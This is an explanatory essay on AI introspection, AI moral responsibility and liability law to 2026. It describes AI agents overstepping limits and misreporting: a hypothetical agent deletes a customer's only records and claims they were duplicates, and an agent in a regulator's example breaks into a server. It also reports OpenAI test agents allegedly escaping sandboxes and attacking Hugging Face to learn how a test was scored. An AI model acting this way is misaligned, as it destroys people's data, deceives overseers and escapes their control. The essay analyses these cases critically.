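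A high score on an introspection test may be weak evidence of introspection. In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed a model nine sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked which one (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*). The model was right 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. But the alteration left such an obvious trace that a simple statistical test could find it at well above chance even in an untrained network. When the researchers made the alteration a few layers later, the model's score fell to 38%.

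At the end of 2026, there is good evidence that some models can sometimes report that something has interfered with them. There is much less evidence that they can report why they gave an ordinary answer, which is what people usually ask. The newest closed models may be better at both.

### Where the likeness to human confabulation fails

Some of these failures closely resemble human ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition using common ideas about how people add, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings using common ideas about why people choose them. Claude Opus 4.1 gave reasons for a word it hadn't chosen, much as people given a photograph they hadn't chosen gave reasons for choosing it. In both cases, the false explanations sound as confident as true ones.

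A hiring manager who confabulates is sincere, because she doesn't know that race affected her decision. A model that omits an influence from its answer may not be sincere in this way. If it discussed a hint in its reasoning, it is more like a manager who mentions the applicant's race in her private notes but not in her letter to him. It is also unclear whether a model has any beliefs that its reports could sincerely express.

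A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses every word of it to calculate what comes next. The shoppers explained their choices only afterwards, so their explanations couldn't have affected what they chose. Researchers can test how much this matters by cutting the reasoning short or putting mistakes into it. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues did this to Claude models, the effect on the final answer varied widely between tasks. A chain of thought can therefore leave out an important influence and still help cause the answer.

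People also learn from others how to talk about their minds, but they learn from descriptions of creatures like themselves, whereas a model learns mostly from human descriptions of human minds. Its developers then train it further, which can affect what it says about itself. A model that describes itself as a language model is right, but as Lindsey points out, it may say so only because of its training, without having examined anything. The same could be true when a model denies having thoughts or says it has feelings.

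The biggest difference between people and language models is how easily others can check their self-reports. Psychologists couldn't have the same shopper choose again with the stockings in a different order and no memory of the first choice. Researchers can do this with a model as often as they like. They can also compare it with a nearly identical model, or change one part of its activations and observe the effect. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's decision and its report of that decision depend on the same internal mechanisms. This would show whether the report has the right kind of source, even if nobody could interpret its content.

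Suppose the hiring manager's firm asks a language model to assess applicants, and it advises against one, saying he has too little experience. The firm shouldn't put much trust in this explanation, but it can run a test that the applicant whom the manager turned down had no way to run on her. Like the developer of the hiring program, it can compare versions of the applicant's file that differ only in race. It should run each version a few hundred times, since a single different result might be due to chance. If the advice differs between versions much more than chance would explain, his race made a difference, whatever reason the model gave.

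## Whether an AI system can itself be responsible, 2019 to 2026

Matthias and Sparrow both concluded that when a machine does harm, the machine itself isn't responsible. Since 2019 several philosophers have debated whether that must always be true. The question has become more practical because people now leave long tasks to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by running programs, editing files and sending messages. Most of these agents use a language model to decide what to do next.

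Suppose a small accountancy firm tells an AI agent to move its customer files to a new system by Monday. The transfer keeps failing because one customer, a baker, has records in an old format. The agent looks for other copies of the baker's records and finds none. It then deletes the records, and the transfer goes through. When the firm's owner asks what happened to them, the agent says they were duplicates.

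The baker has good reason to blame the firm, which let the agent delete files that nobody had backed up. She may also have reason to blame the company that developed the agent. It is less clear whether she could sensibly blame the agent.

### Three conditions for free will

List thinks an AI system has free will if it meets the same three conditions he applies to people. It must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. He counts an internal state as a belief if it represents how things are, and as a desire if it represents something to achieve, so neither has to involve feeling.

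List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether they belong to the best explanation of what it does. He adapts this approach from Daniel Dennett, who held that anything we can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it is by definition an intentional agent. List treats a successful explanation of this kind only as evidence that the system meets the conditions, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

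The accountancy agent seems to pass. It was trying to finish by Monday, and it had worked out that the baker's records were blocking the transfer. The owner would learn nothing useful from seeing the billions of multiplications behind the deletion. He also wants to know why the agent deleted the records instead of reporting the problem. List argues that such explanations make sense only if the agent had both options, and he thinks deterministic machinery doesn't take these options away, in AI systems or in people.

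On List's account, the aim of meeting the deadline controlled the deletion if the agent would not have deleted the records without that aim, and would still have deleted them with it in similar circumstances. The firm could test this by giving the agent dummy files and running the task a few hundred times, with and without a deadline. The explanation in terms of goals would look right if the deletions depended on the deadline, but not if they depended on something irrelevant, such as the order of the files.

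List doesn't attribute free will to a thermostat. One can say that it "believes" a room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well. He says much the same of a chess computer. This is sensible, but it means that if researchers learned to explain an AI system's behaviour easily from its activations alone, List would have less reason to think it has free will.

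A language model may also give different answers to different users, which casts doubt on whether it has stable beliefs. List regards this as largely an empirical question. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models learn representations of places and dates that are robust to changes in a prompt's wording.

Responsibility requires more than free will in this sense. List thinks that great apes probably have it, but nobody holds an ape morally responsible, because apes largely lack the capacity for moral thought. According to Gogoshin's summary of List's view in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), an AI system would also have to judge its options by moral standards, respond correctly to those judgments, and be able to get the information they depend on. A company can meet such requirements through an ethics committee or a compliance department.

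The accountancy agent could probably write a good paragraph on why a firm shouldn't destroy a customer's only records. That would show that it can produce moral judgments, but not that they affect what it does. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, gave a language model moral dilemmas and took its changes of answer as evidence that it responds to reasons. The model changed its answers in response to new details such as personal relationships and social pressure. But giving way to social pressure is often a failure to respond to reasons, and an answer about an imaginary dilemma is weak evidence of how the model would act. A better test would be to repeat the transfer with a note saying that the files are a customer's only records, and see whether the agent stops.

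### Whether sampling is choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not responsible for anything. He thinks a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend can defend the deception or disown it, whereas someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure has committed herself to nothing. For Keshet, commitment requires two things. The agent must have what he calls intrinsic intentionality, which means that its thoughts are about something *for the agent*, and not just for people who interpret them. The agent must also be able to see its actions as its own.

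The title of Keshet's article refers to the random draw by which a computer usually picks each token. He is right that this draw isn't a choice. If an unlikely draw led the agent to delete the records, we would have no reason to blame it more. But List doesn't rely on random draws, and he would say that the agent would have the same options if engineers removed the randomness. Keshet's case therefore depends on his claims about intentionality and ownership.

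Keshet explains intentionality with the example of a thermometer. If it shows the wrong temperature, it is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. He gives several reasons for thinking language models are similar. Developers train them to predict the next token, not to tell the truth. The models learn how words relate to other words, without contact with the things the words stand for. During training, they only continue existing texts, without sampling anything themselves.

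These reasons are weaker than they look. Evolution didn't select human brains for knowing the truth either, but accurate beliefs helped people survive, and accurate representations may help a model predict text. The accountancy agent also has some contact with the files it writes about. When it runs a command, a real file disappears, and when it is wrong about a file, it gets an error message and tries something else. Keshet's point about sampling describes only the first stage of training. Developers now usually have the model attempt tasks afterwards, and they score its attempts and adjust its weights accordingly, so the model does learn from its own samples.

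Keshet could answer that an error message is just more text, and that even a model with a camera relies mostly on patterns in language. But he accepts that a physical process might produce intrinsic intentionality, and he doesn't say what sort of process would. He has therefore given reasons to doubt that the agent's states mean anything to it, but he hasn't shown that they don't.

### Recognising an act as one's own

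Keshet thinks language models can't take ownership of what they produce. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another defend breaking one, without treating either claim as binding. People contradict themselves too, but an employer can remind an employee of what she said the day before, which nobody can do with an agent that keeps no record of earlier conversations. This is a serious limit on some systems, but the limit isn't inherent to language models, because engineers can give an agent a lasting memory.

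The philosopher John Perry described the difference between knowing that an act happened and recognising it as one's own. He once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known all along that someone was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack in his trolley only when he thought "*I* am making a mess".

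Likewise, the accountancy agent might read in a log that "agent 7" had deleted a customer's only records, and judge that agent 7 had behaved badly, without realizing that it was agent 7. More facts about what each agent did might not help. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world but don't know which of the two they are. Similarly, two copies of the agent could both read the complete logs and still not know which copy they were.

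Philosophers disagree about whether first-person knowledge requires conscious experience. Some think it does. Others think a system has first-person knowledge when information about itself directly guides what it does, without the system having to work out whom the information is about. On the second view, an AI agent could have it. Some models seem to keep track of whether they meant to write a word, though Lindsey made one get this wrong by altering its activations.

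Ownership also matters for the agent's false account. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, points out that anyone who asserts something is responsible to the listener for its truth. The agent falsely said that the records were duplicates, so someone seems to owe the owner an apology or an excuse. Some philosophers say that the company behind the chatbot owes it, because the chatbot is merely the company's proxy. Löhr thinks that we can't make sense of our conversations with chatbots this way. He concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include chatbots or accept that they don't really make assertions.

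Löhr prefers to broaden the notion, but the alternative isn't absurd. A driver with a broken fuel gauge can complain to the manufacturer without supposing that the gauge asserted anything. However, the agent looks more like a speaker than a gauge does, because the owner can ask it how it knew that the records were duplicates and perhaps get it to withdraw the claim. It still may not have lied. Its log showed that it had found no other copies, but models often explain themselves with a plausible guess, and "duplicates" is a very common reason for deleting files.

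### Whether a responsible agent must be able to feel

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms can't be responsible because they feel nothing. She starts from the philosophers' idea of a zombie, a creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie might give to charity or betray its friends without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks it wouldn't be a moral agent. In her view, nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like, and a being that feels nothing can't value anything.

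In one of Véliz's examples, a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the person's aching arms are only an instruction to the robot, not a *reason*, since it doesn't care about them. She adds that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That was true of most software in 2021, but people now change what language models do by giving them reasons in ordinary English. If the owner had mentioned that the baker needed her records for a tax inspection, the agent might well have left them alone. Véliz could reply that the agent still wouldn't have cared about the baker.

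Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks whether a being without experiences would lack any of four of the abilities that moral agency requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding why things are right or wrong. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport when she goes there, without the belief feeling like anything. The concept of equality has no particular feel either. Pain does feel like something, but people use the concept of pain to think about someone else's pain without feeling it themselves. They also understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though they can't imagine what an octopus feels.

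The obvious reply is that all these people have felt something. Véliz says a moral agent needn't have experienced every kind of pain, but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler doubts that a little experience could teach so much. Having been sad doesn't tell someone what depression is like, and a person with depression may be annoyed by the suggestion that it does. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative. It also won't persuade people who think responsibility depends on emotions. Semler doesn't claim that any existing AI system has all four abilities.

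Who is right may depend on the kind of responsibility in question. To be answerable for the deletion, the agent would have to give reasons, follow criticism of them and change course, and it is hard to see why that requires feelings. Basic desert is different because deserving blame usually means deserving something unpleasant, if only guilt or other people's anger. A being that can't feel anything can't suffer this, so it would be pointless to say it deserves to. Vallor and Vierkant make the related point that blame works only on someone vulnerable to it. Nobody knows whether any current AI system has experiences.

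### Values that somebody engineered

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots couldn't be responsible even if they had all the capacities that moral agency requires. They start from Mele's view that an agent's history can undermine its responsibility, as brainwashing does in his example of Beth. They think a robot's history of being engineered deprives it of the autonomy that responsibility requires. Hakli concludes that although AI research can be responsible, AI agents can't be.

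On this view, the accountancy agent isn't to blame for caring more about the deadline than about the baker, because others made it that way. But parents also shape their children's values, often deliberately, and start long before the children can assess them. People still blame the adults those children become. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right about robots, engineering must differ from upbringing in some way that affects responsibility.

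Developers have much more control over a model than parents have over a child. They can choose all its training data, score millions of its attempts and start again if they dislike the result. Yet in one respect, training a model is closer to a strict upbringing than to designing a clock, because developers don't write its values line by line. They adjust its weights until it behaves well enough on their tests, and it may pick up other behaviours on the way. If training rewarded the accountancy agent for finishing tasks, it may have learned to remove whatever stood in the way, even though no engineer wanted that.

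An accidental habit doesn't make an agent any more responsible, because it is no more under the agent's control than a planned one. It matters more whether the agent can examine its values and change them. Teenagers argue with their parents, try other ways of living, and keep or drop what they were taught. A language model can criticise its values in conversation, but its weights normally stay the same afterwards. Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion is therefore plausible for most current agents. It would be less plausible for an agent that kept learning for years and revised its aims in response to what happened to it.

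Anthropic touches on this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and act, and which it uses to train them. Anthropic writes that "everyone's character comes from somewhere" and hopes that Claude's actions can still express values that Claude endorses. This is close to Frankfurt's view that it doesn't matter who gave a person the desires she identifies with. But Anthropic accepts that Claude's endorsement of the constitution isn't strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on it helped produce the endorsement. For the same reason, the endorsement is weak evidence that the values are Claude's own.

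### Whether anyone could punish an AI system

Punishing someone means doing something unwelcome to her because of what she did, usually in a way that expresses condemnation. But developers can retrain a model by changing its weights so that it becomes less likely to delete files, without condemning it or making it suffer. The "reward" they give an attempt is a score they use to calculate how to change the weights, and the model doesn't receive it as an employee receives a bonus.

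Retraining can achieve the result Schlick wanted from punishment, but it does so by altering the agent directly rather than by giving it a motive. In that way it is more like what happened to Beth than like a fine. It also weakens the case for blaming the agent afterwards, because a successfully retrained model is like Hume's reformed offender.

It is also hard to say what one would punish. List says that free will belongs to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, but this doesn't settle whether the responsible system is one running copy or the model that thousands of copies share.

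| Target | Possible punishment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The copy that did the work | Shutting it down | It would have stopped anyway when it finished the task |
| The weights | Withdrawing them from use | Other copies with the same weights deleted nothing |
| The company | A fine | The company has money to lose, but it isn't the AI system |

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch argued that punishing an AI system isn't incoherent, since the law already punishes corporations, which have no minds of their own in the ordinary sense. Most of the deterrence they describe would act on people. For example, destroying a valuable system might make developers and owners more careful. Convicting the system might also show victims that society condemns what happened to them. But Abbott and Sarch thought that punishment could encourage people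 to treat AI systems as persons with rights, and they concluded that more modest changes to the law on human conduct would probably achieve as much with fewer drawbacks.

In 2025 Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested whether threats and promised payments affect language models. They gave several models difficult science and engineering questions, sometimes adding, for example, an offer of a large tip or a threat to kick a puppy. Overall, neither threats nor offers significantly changed the models' accuracy. Some additions raised accuracy on particular questions and lowered it on others, but the researchers couldn't predict which effect an addition would have.

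This suggests that models don't work harder for money, as people may. It is weaker evidence about misconduct, because a model that can't give a better answer to a physics question may still be able to leave a file alone. A warning might have stopped the accountancy agent from deleting the records. But it might have worked only by telling the agent how much the records mattered, in which case a polite note would have worked just as well.

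### Holding machines responsible without desert

Some philosophers think people could hold machines responsible without supposing that machines deserve to suffer. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability. Gogoshin explains that the first depends on an agent's character, the second on its judgments and the third on its regard for others. A machine with only one of these features could be responsible only in the corresponding sense.

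If the accountancy agent regularly deletes whatever blocks a deadline, the deletion reflects a lasting trait and so may be attributable to the agent. The owner also treated the agent as answerable by asking for its reasons, though it answered badly. Accountability is the hardest to apply because it depends on the agent's regard for the baker. Tigard accepts that correcting a machine by sanctions falls short of the responsibility we ascribe to people. He also warns that sanctions are less likely to work on a machine more intelligent than people.

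Gogoshin goes further and argues that when we blame and praise people, we have never demanded much more than good behaviour. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts him, and next time he turns up. He may now be keeping his promises only to avoid resentment, but his friends can't know his motives and will usually be satisfied. Gogoshin thinks we should ask only for reliable good behaviour from a robot, since that is all we ask of one another.

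This view underestimates what people ask of each other. The friend would probably be hurt to learn that the man came only to avoid a scene. The view also helps the accountancy agent only if destroying records and misreporting it are rare lapses, because Gogoshin's standard is reliability, and an agent that regularly did such things would fail it.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems can't be responsible and argues that we lose little as a result, because blame often does harm. Gogoshin repeats the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota, which once punished individual assembly-line workers for mistakes. The workers hid their mistakes, small faults grew into large ones, and the cars were poor. Toyota then began to treat a reported mistake as useful information about the whole process, and its cars improved greatly. Waller says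 that air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change.

Two success stories can't show that blame is generally useless, but the lesson fits the accountancy firm well. Gogoshin would want to know why the agent was able to delete files without permission and why nobody had made a backup. The people a system affects should also learn how often it fails, and agree to its use, before anyone deploys it. Developers could make Toyota's old mistake during training by giving a model lower scores for admitting an error than for hiding one, which may teach it to say that the missing records were duplicates.

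### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution treats Claude as responsible for what it does, at least in the sense of having duties to live up to. It says Claude should "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes" and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety. When Claude works with other AI agents, including copies of itself, it should remain responsible for its own conduct and not go along with a group that is doing harm. Anthropic also says it takes full responsibility for its own actions, so it doesn't present Claude's responsibility as replacing the company's.

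These passages describe what Anthropic wants and aren't evidence that Claude meets the conditions for responsibility. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. But expecting Claude to own its mistakes may still be useful, as McGeer thinks such expectations are among people. Parents treat children as slightly more responsible than they are for much the same reason. Training a model to own its mistakes may improve its conduct, whether or not it understands why it should own them.

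If Claude had been the accountancy agent and had already deleted the records, following the constitution would have meant telling the owner that it had deleted them to finish on time and had found no other copy. A model can easily write that it takes full responsibility, but that would not help the baker. An accurate report might let the firm recover her files before the old disk was wiped.

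## Who answers in law for what an AI system does, up to 2026

If the baker sues over her lost records, the judge will decide whether some person or company must pay her. The judge can usually do so without deciding who deserves blame, and won't ask whether determinism is true or whether the accountancy firm's AI agent has free will. The baker can't sue the agent. AI systems are property in law, as *Operational Agency* (2026) explains, so they have no legal duties and can't owe compensation.

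### Carelessness, defective products and employees

The baker's most obvious claim is for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. She would have to show that the firm owed her such care, that it fell short, and that this caused her loss. Judges compare the defendant with a reasonable person, even if he couldn't have lived up to that standard. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer's haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers said he had used his own best judgment and shouldn't suffer for not being cleverer. The court still held him to the standard of a prudent man. A philosopher might excuse the farmer if he couldn't have known better, but his neighbour needed to be able to count on a certain level of care.

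The harm must also have been foreseeable. A defendant need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, not how it would come about (*Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, The Business Times).

This rule is harder to apply to AI agents. A May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator describes a woman who asks an agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down, so the agent breaks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its written reasoning shows that it would normally have checked with her, but concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

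Whether this harm was foreseeable depends on how a judge describes it. Few people would expect booking a class to cause a data breach, but a developer might well expect an agent to do damage while getting round an obstacle. Each incident that becomes public also makes the next one easier to foresee.

A second kind of claim is against the maker of a defective product. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains that in American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. The baker could argue that the developer should have made the agent ask for permission before it deleted anything. American courts used to treat software as information or a service, which made such claims difficult, but this is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot, a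 federal judge in Florida allowed several claims based partly on the chatbot's design to proceed. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the judge didn't decide whether the claims were true, or need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person.

An employer also has to pay for most wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. The hiring manager's firm could be liable for her discrimination although nobody above her knew of it. This rule does not directly cover AI agents, because it requires a wrong by the employee, who is a legal person, and an AI agent has no legal duties to break. *Operational Agency* describes tort law, the law of compensation for harm, as built for tools that people control and for people with their own legal status, and autonomous agents fit neither category well.

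*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes different rules for different ways of using AI. Product law would apply when someone uses a system only as a tool. When a user and an agent plan something together, courts would adapt their independent-contractor test, which depends on who controlled the work.

### Electronic persons and Air Canada's chatbot

Legislators could instead make AI systems legal persons. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots "the status of electronic persons", so that the robots themselves would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Robots wouldn't have needed minds to have this status, since companies are legal persons too.

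More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the Parliament itself was recommending that any new liability rules start from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. Gervais and Nay cite Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger's view that the proposal failed because nobody had made clear which rights and duties the new status would bring. A company could also have used the status to make its riskiest robots liable for the harm they caused, while leaving them no money to pay compensation.

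Air Canada tried a similar argument with no statute to support it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. It wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, and the airline refused to give him the discount. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

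In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including fees. The tribunal said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the sum was small. But if the airline's argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot, which had no assets to pay him.

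### California's statute and Europe's directives

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. No defendant was known to have won with this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), gives Air Canada's failed attempt as its example and presents the law as a precaution.

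The statute lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was partly at fault. Business groups had feared that the bill would bar all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The statute doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and claimants still have to prove their case.

If the baker sued in California, the accountancy firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had deleted her records on its own. It could still argue that nobody in its position would have expected this, or that the developer was more to blame. Matthias's argument that people can't control what they can't predict therefore has less force, but it still counts as evidence about foreseeability. The statute still helps claimants, because a company has to defend its own precautions instead of pointing to the machine's independence.

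The European Union has focused more on how claimants can prove their case when nobody fully understands the AI system involved. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

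A new Product Liability Directive did become law. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. When judges decide whether a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, they must consider whether it can keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, they may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

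The directive has large gaps, though. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. The baker would get nothing for her records because she kept them for her business. An applicant whom a hiring program turned down because of his race would also get nothing under the directive, which doesn't cover discrimination, but he could use other laws.

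The Business Times warns that if companies must pay for accidents whether or not they were careful, they lose their incentive to test their products. This seems wrong where testing prevents accidents, because a company doesn't have to pay for accidents it prevents. The warning applies better to shared compensation funds, unless careful companies pay less into them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

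In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full abilities, it removed some of the safeguards used in its public versions and ran the models in test environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data.

About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, while the independent evaluator METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states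 say that the company learned its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over hacking by AI agents. In the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. He wants a court to order it to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay penalties.

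OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot". It said in a statement that without proper safeguards AI agents could now take dangerous actions that "no human directed" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

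Bonta's claims are allegations, and no ruling on them had been reported by early December 2026. Both descriptions of the attack could be true. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites a passer-by, nobody directed the dog, but the bite was foreseeable. A court will have to consider what OpenAI knew and what it did about it. According to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, a French report on the complaint, the state alleges this sequence:

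- **May 26:** someone spots an agent on the internet.
- **June 27:** a monitoring tool raises an alert.
- **July 4:** a service that the agents have been using breaks down.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumes its tests without closer monitoring.

The state also alleges that OpenAI didn't monitor its agents' written reasoning in real time during training, although it did so for models its own staff used. During the attack, one agent wrote that it was targeting a third party and that the test might not allow this. A person or program monitoring this reasoning might have stopped the agent.

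If these claims are accurate, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape. Pusateri's reply doesn't help much, because OpenAI could have planned for a challenge that every major lab has identified. Showing that other labs took no more care wouldn't be a complete defence either. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although many other tugs also lacked them.

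OpenAI's best argument may be that someone has to test dangerous models to find out what they can do. That is a good reason to run such tests, but not to run them where they could harm the public. Car makers, for example, do their crash tests away from public roads.

### People as employers and people as dog owners

Gervais, a law professor, and Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, propose that courts treat an AI agent's actions as intentional when this serves a legal purpose, and then attribute those actions to the people and companies behind the agent. They point out that judges have never been able to look inside anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man said he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. To convict a company, courts often attribute an employee's intentions to it.

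Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider five factors: how far the agent acted on its own initiative, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. To test persistence, they told an agent to build a working web server and kept introducing faults. In 50 trials, the agent changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but never switched goals. Judges often infer a person's purpose from this kind of persistence.

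However, persistence in a task isn't evidence of an intention to harm. The accountancy agent may have kept trying to finish the transfer without intending to harm the baker. The factors also don't settle how to divide the cost. Gervais and Nay would divide it among developers, the companies that deploy a system, those that build it into other products, and users, according to what each decided. This is sensible, but a court would still have to ask the same questions about care and causation that it would have asked without the factors.

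Their proposal is more useful for stopping each party from using the agent's independence as an excuse. It needn't lead to unfair convictions, because they would let a court treat the same act as intentional in a compensation claim but not in a criminal trial. In criminal law, they would focus on people who recklessly expose others to danger.

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph at Harvard start from the law of dogs and their owners. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that they classify agents by how dangerous they are and by whether they are "domesticated", meaning that someone controls them and can answer for them:

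| Type | Danger | Someone to answer for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A military AI system |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

Weinstock compares AI agents to animals. An agent with an identifiable owner is like a dog, whose owner can be sued by anyone it harms. Agents without one are like foxes and wolves, and Weinstock wants rules that keep them away from anything valuable. For example, agents could carry digital "collars" that identify their owners, and a bank's website could turn away any agent without one. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* adds that industry insurance pools or government funds could compensate victims.

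The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an obvious owner, OpenAI, so the attack doesn't fit the wolf scenario, though the magazine describes it as one version of it. The Harvard scheme doesn't separate whether anyone can control an agent from whether anyone who ought to have controlled it can be traced, even though an agent can be out of control while its owner is easy to find. Even the comparison with wolves wouldn't excuse OpenAI, because under American law someone who keeps a wild animal generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. Gervais and Nay add that people design AI systems and choose their objectives, which nobody does for a wolf.

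The two proposals differ most over agents that have no owner. Gervais and Nay assume that a court can find a person or company behind every system. Weinstock expects agents to give tasks to other agents through thousands of layers, until nobody can connect a harm to a human decision. Other agents may keep running after their owners have forgotten them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the related difficulty of a founder who leaves a whole company to AI agents and no longer supervises them.

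Weinstock suggests that ownerless agents might become something like corporations, which people could sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also proposes a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, the "A-corp". Either idea would help victims only if the new entity had money or insurance, and electronic persons had the same weakness. Collars look more promising because they would give courts the name that Gervais and Nay's approach needs and would leave fewer agents without an owner.

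### What a judgment leaves open

As employers' liability shows, a court order to pay doesn't mean that anyone deserves blame. A developer who skips an important test can deserve blame yet owe nothing because, by luck, nobody got hurt. When a company is at fault, a judgment against it may not settle which people inside it were. California, which sued two OpenAI organisations, could win without establishing whether the engineers who restarted the tests, the managers who set the timetable or the executives who decided how much to spend on monitoring were most to blame. Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

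Judges and juries also have to decide what counts as reasonable care, which is partly a moral question. They must weigh the benefits of testing dangerous models against the risk to strangers who never agreed to it. A verdict settles the question for one case, but people can still think the jury allowed too much or too little risk.

A company can often settle a claim without admitting or explaining anything, so the applicant whom the hiring program rejected might get money without learning why they were rejected.

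The law also doesn't settle whether an AI system could itself be responsible. AI systems have no legal duties because legislators and courts haven't given them any, not because anyone has shown that they lack free will. Legal status has often been a poor guide to such questions. Companies have long been legal persons although they feel nothing. Roman law denied that status to slaves, who could feel, reason and choose as well as their owners.
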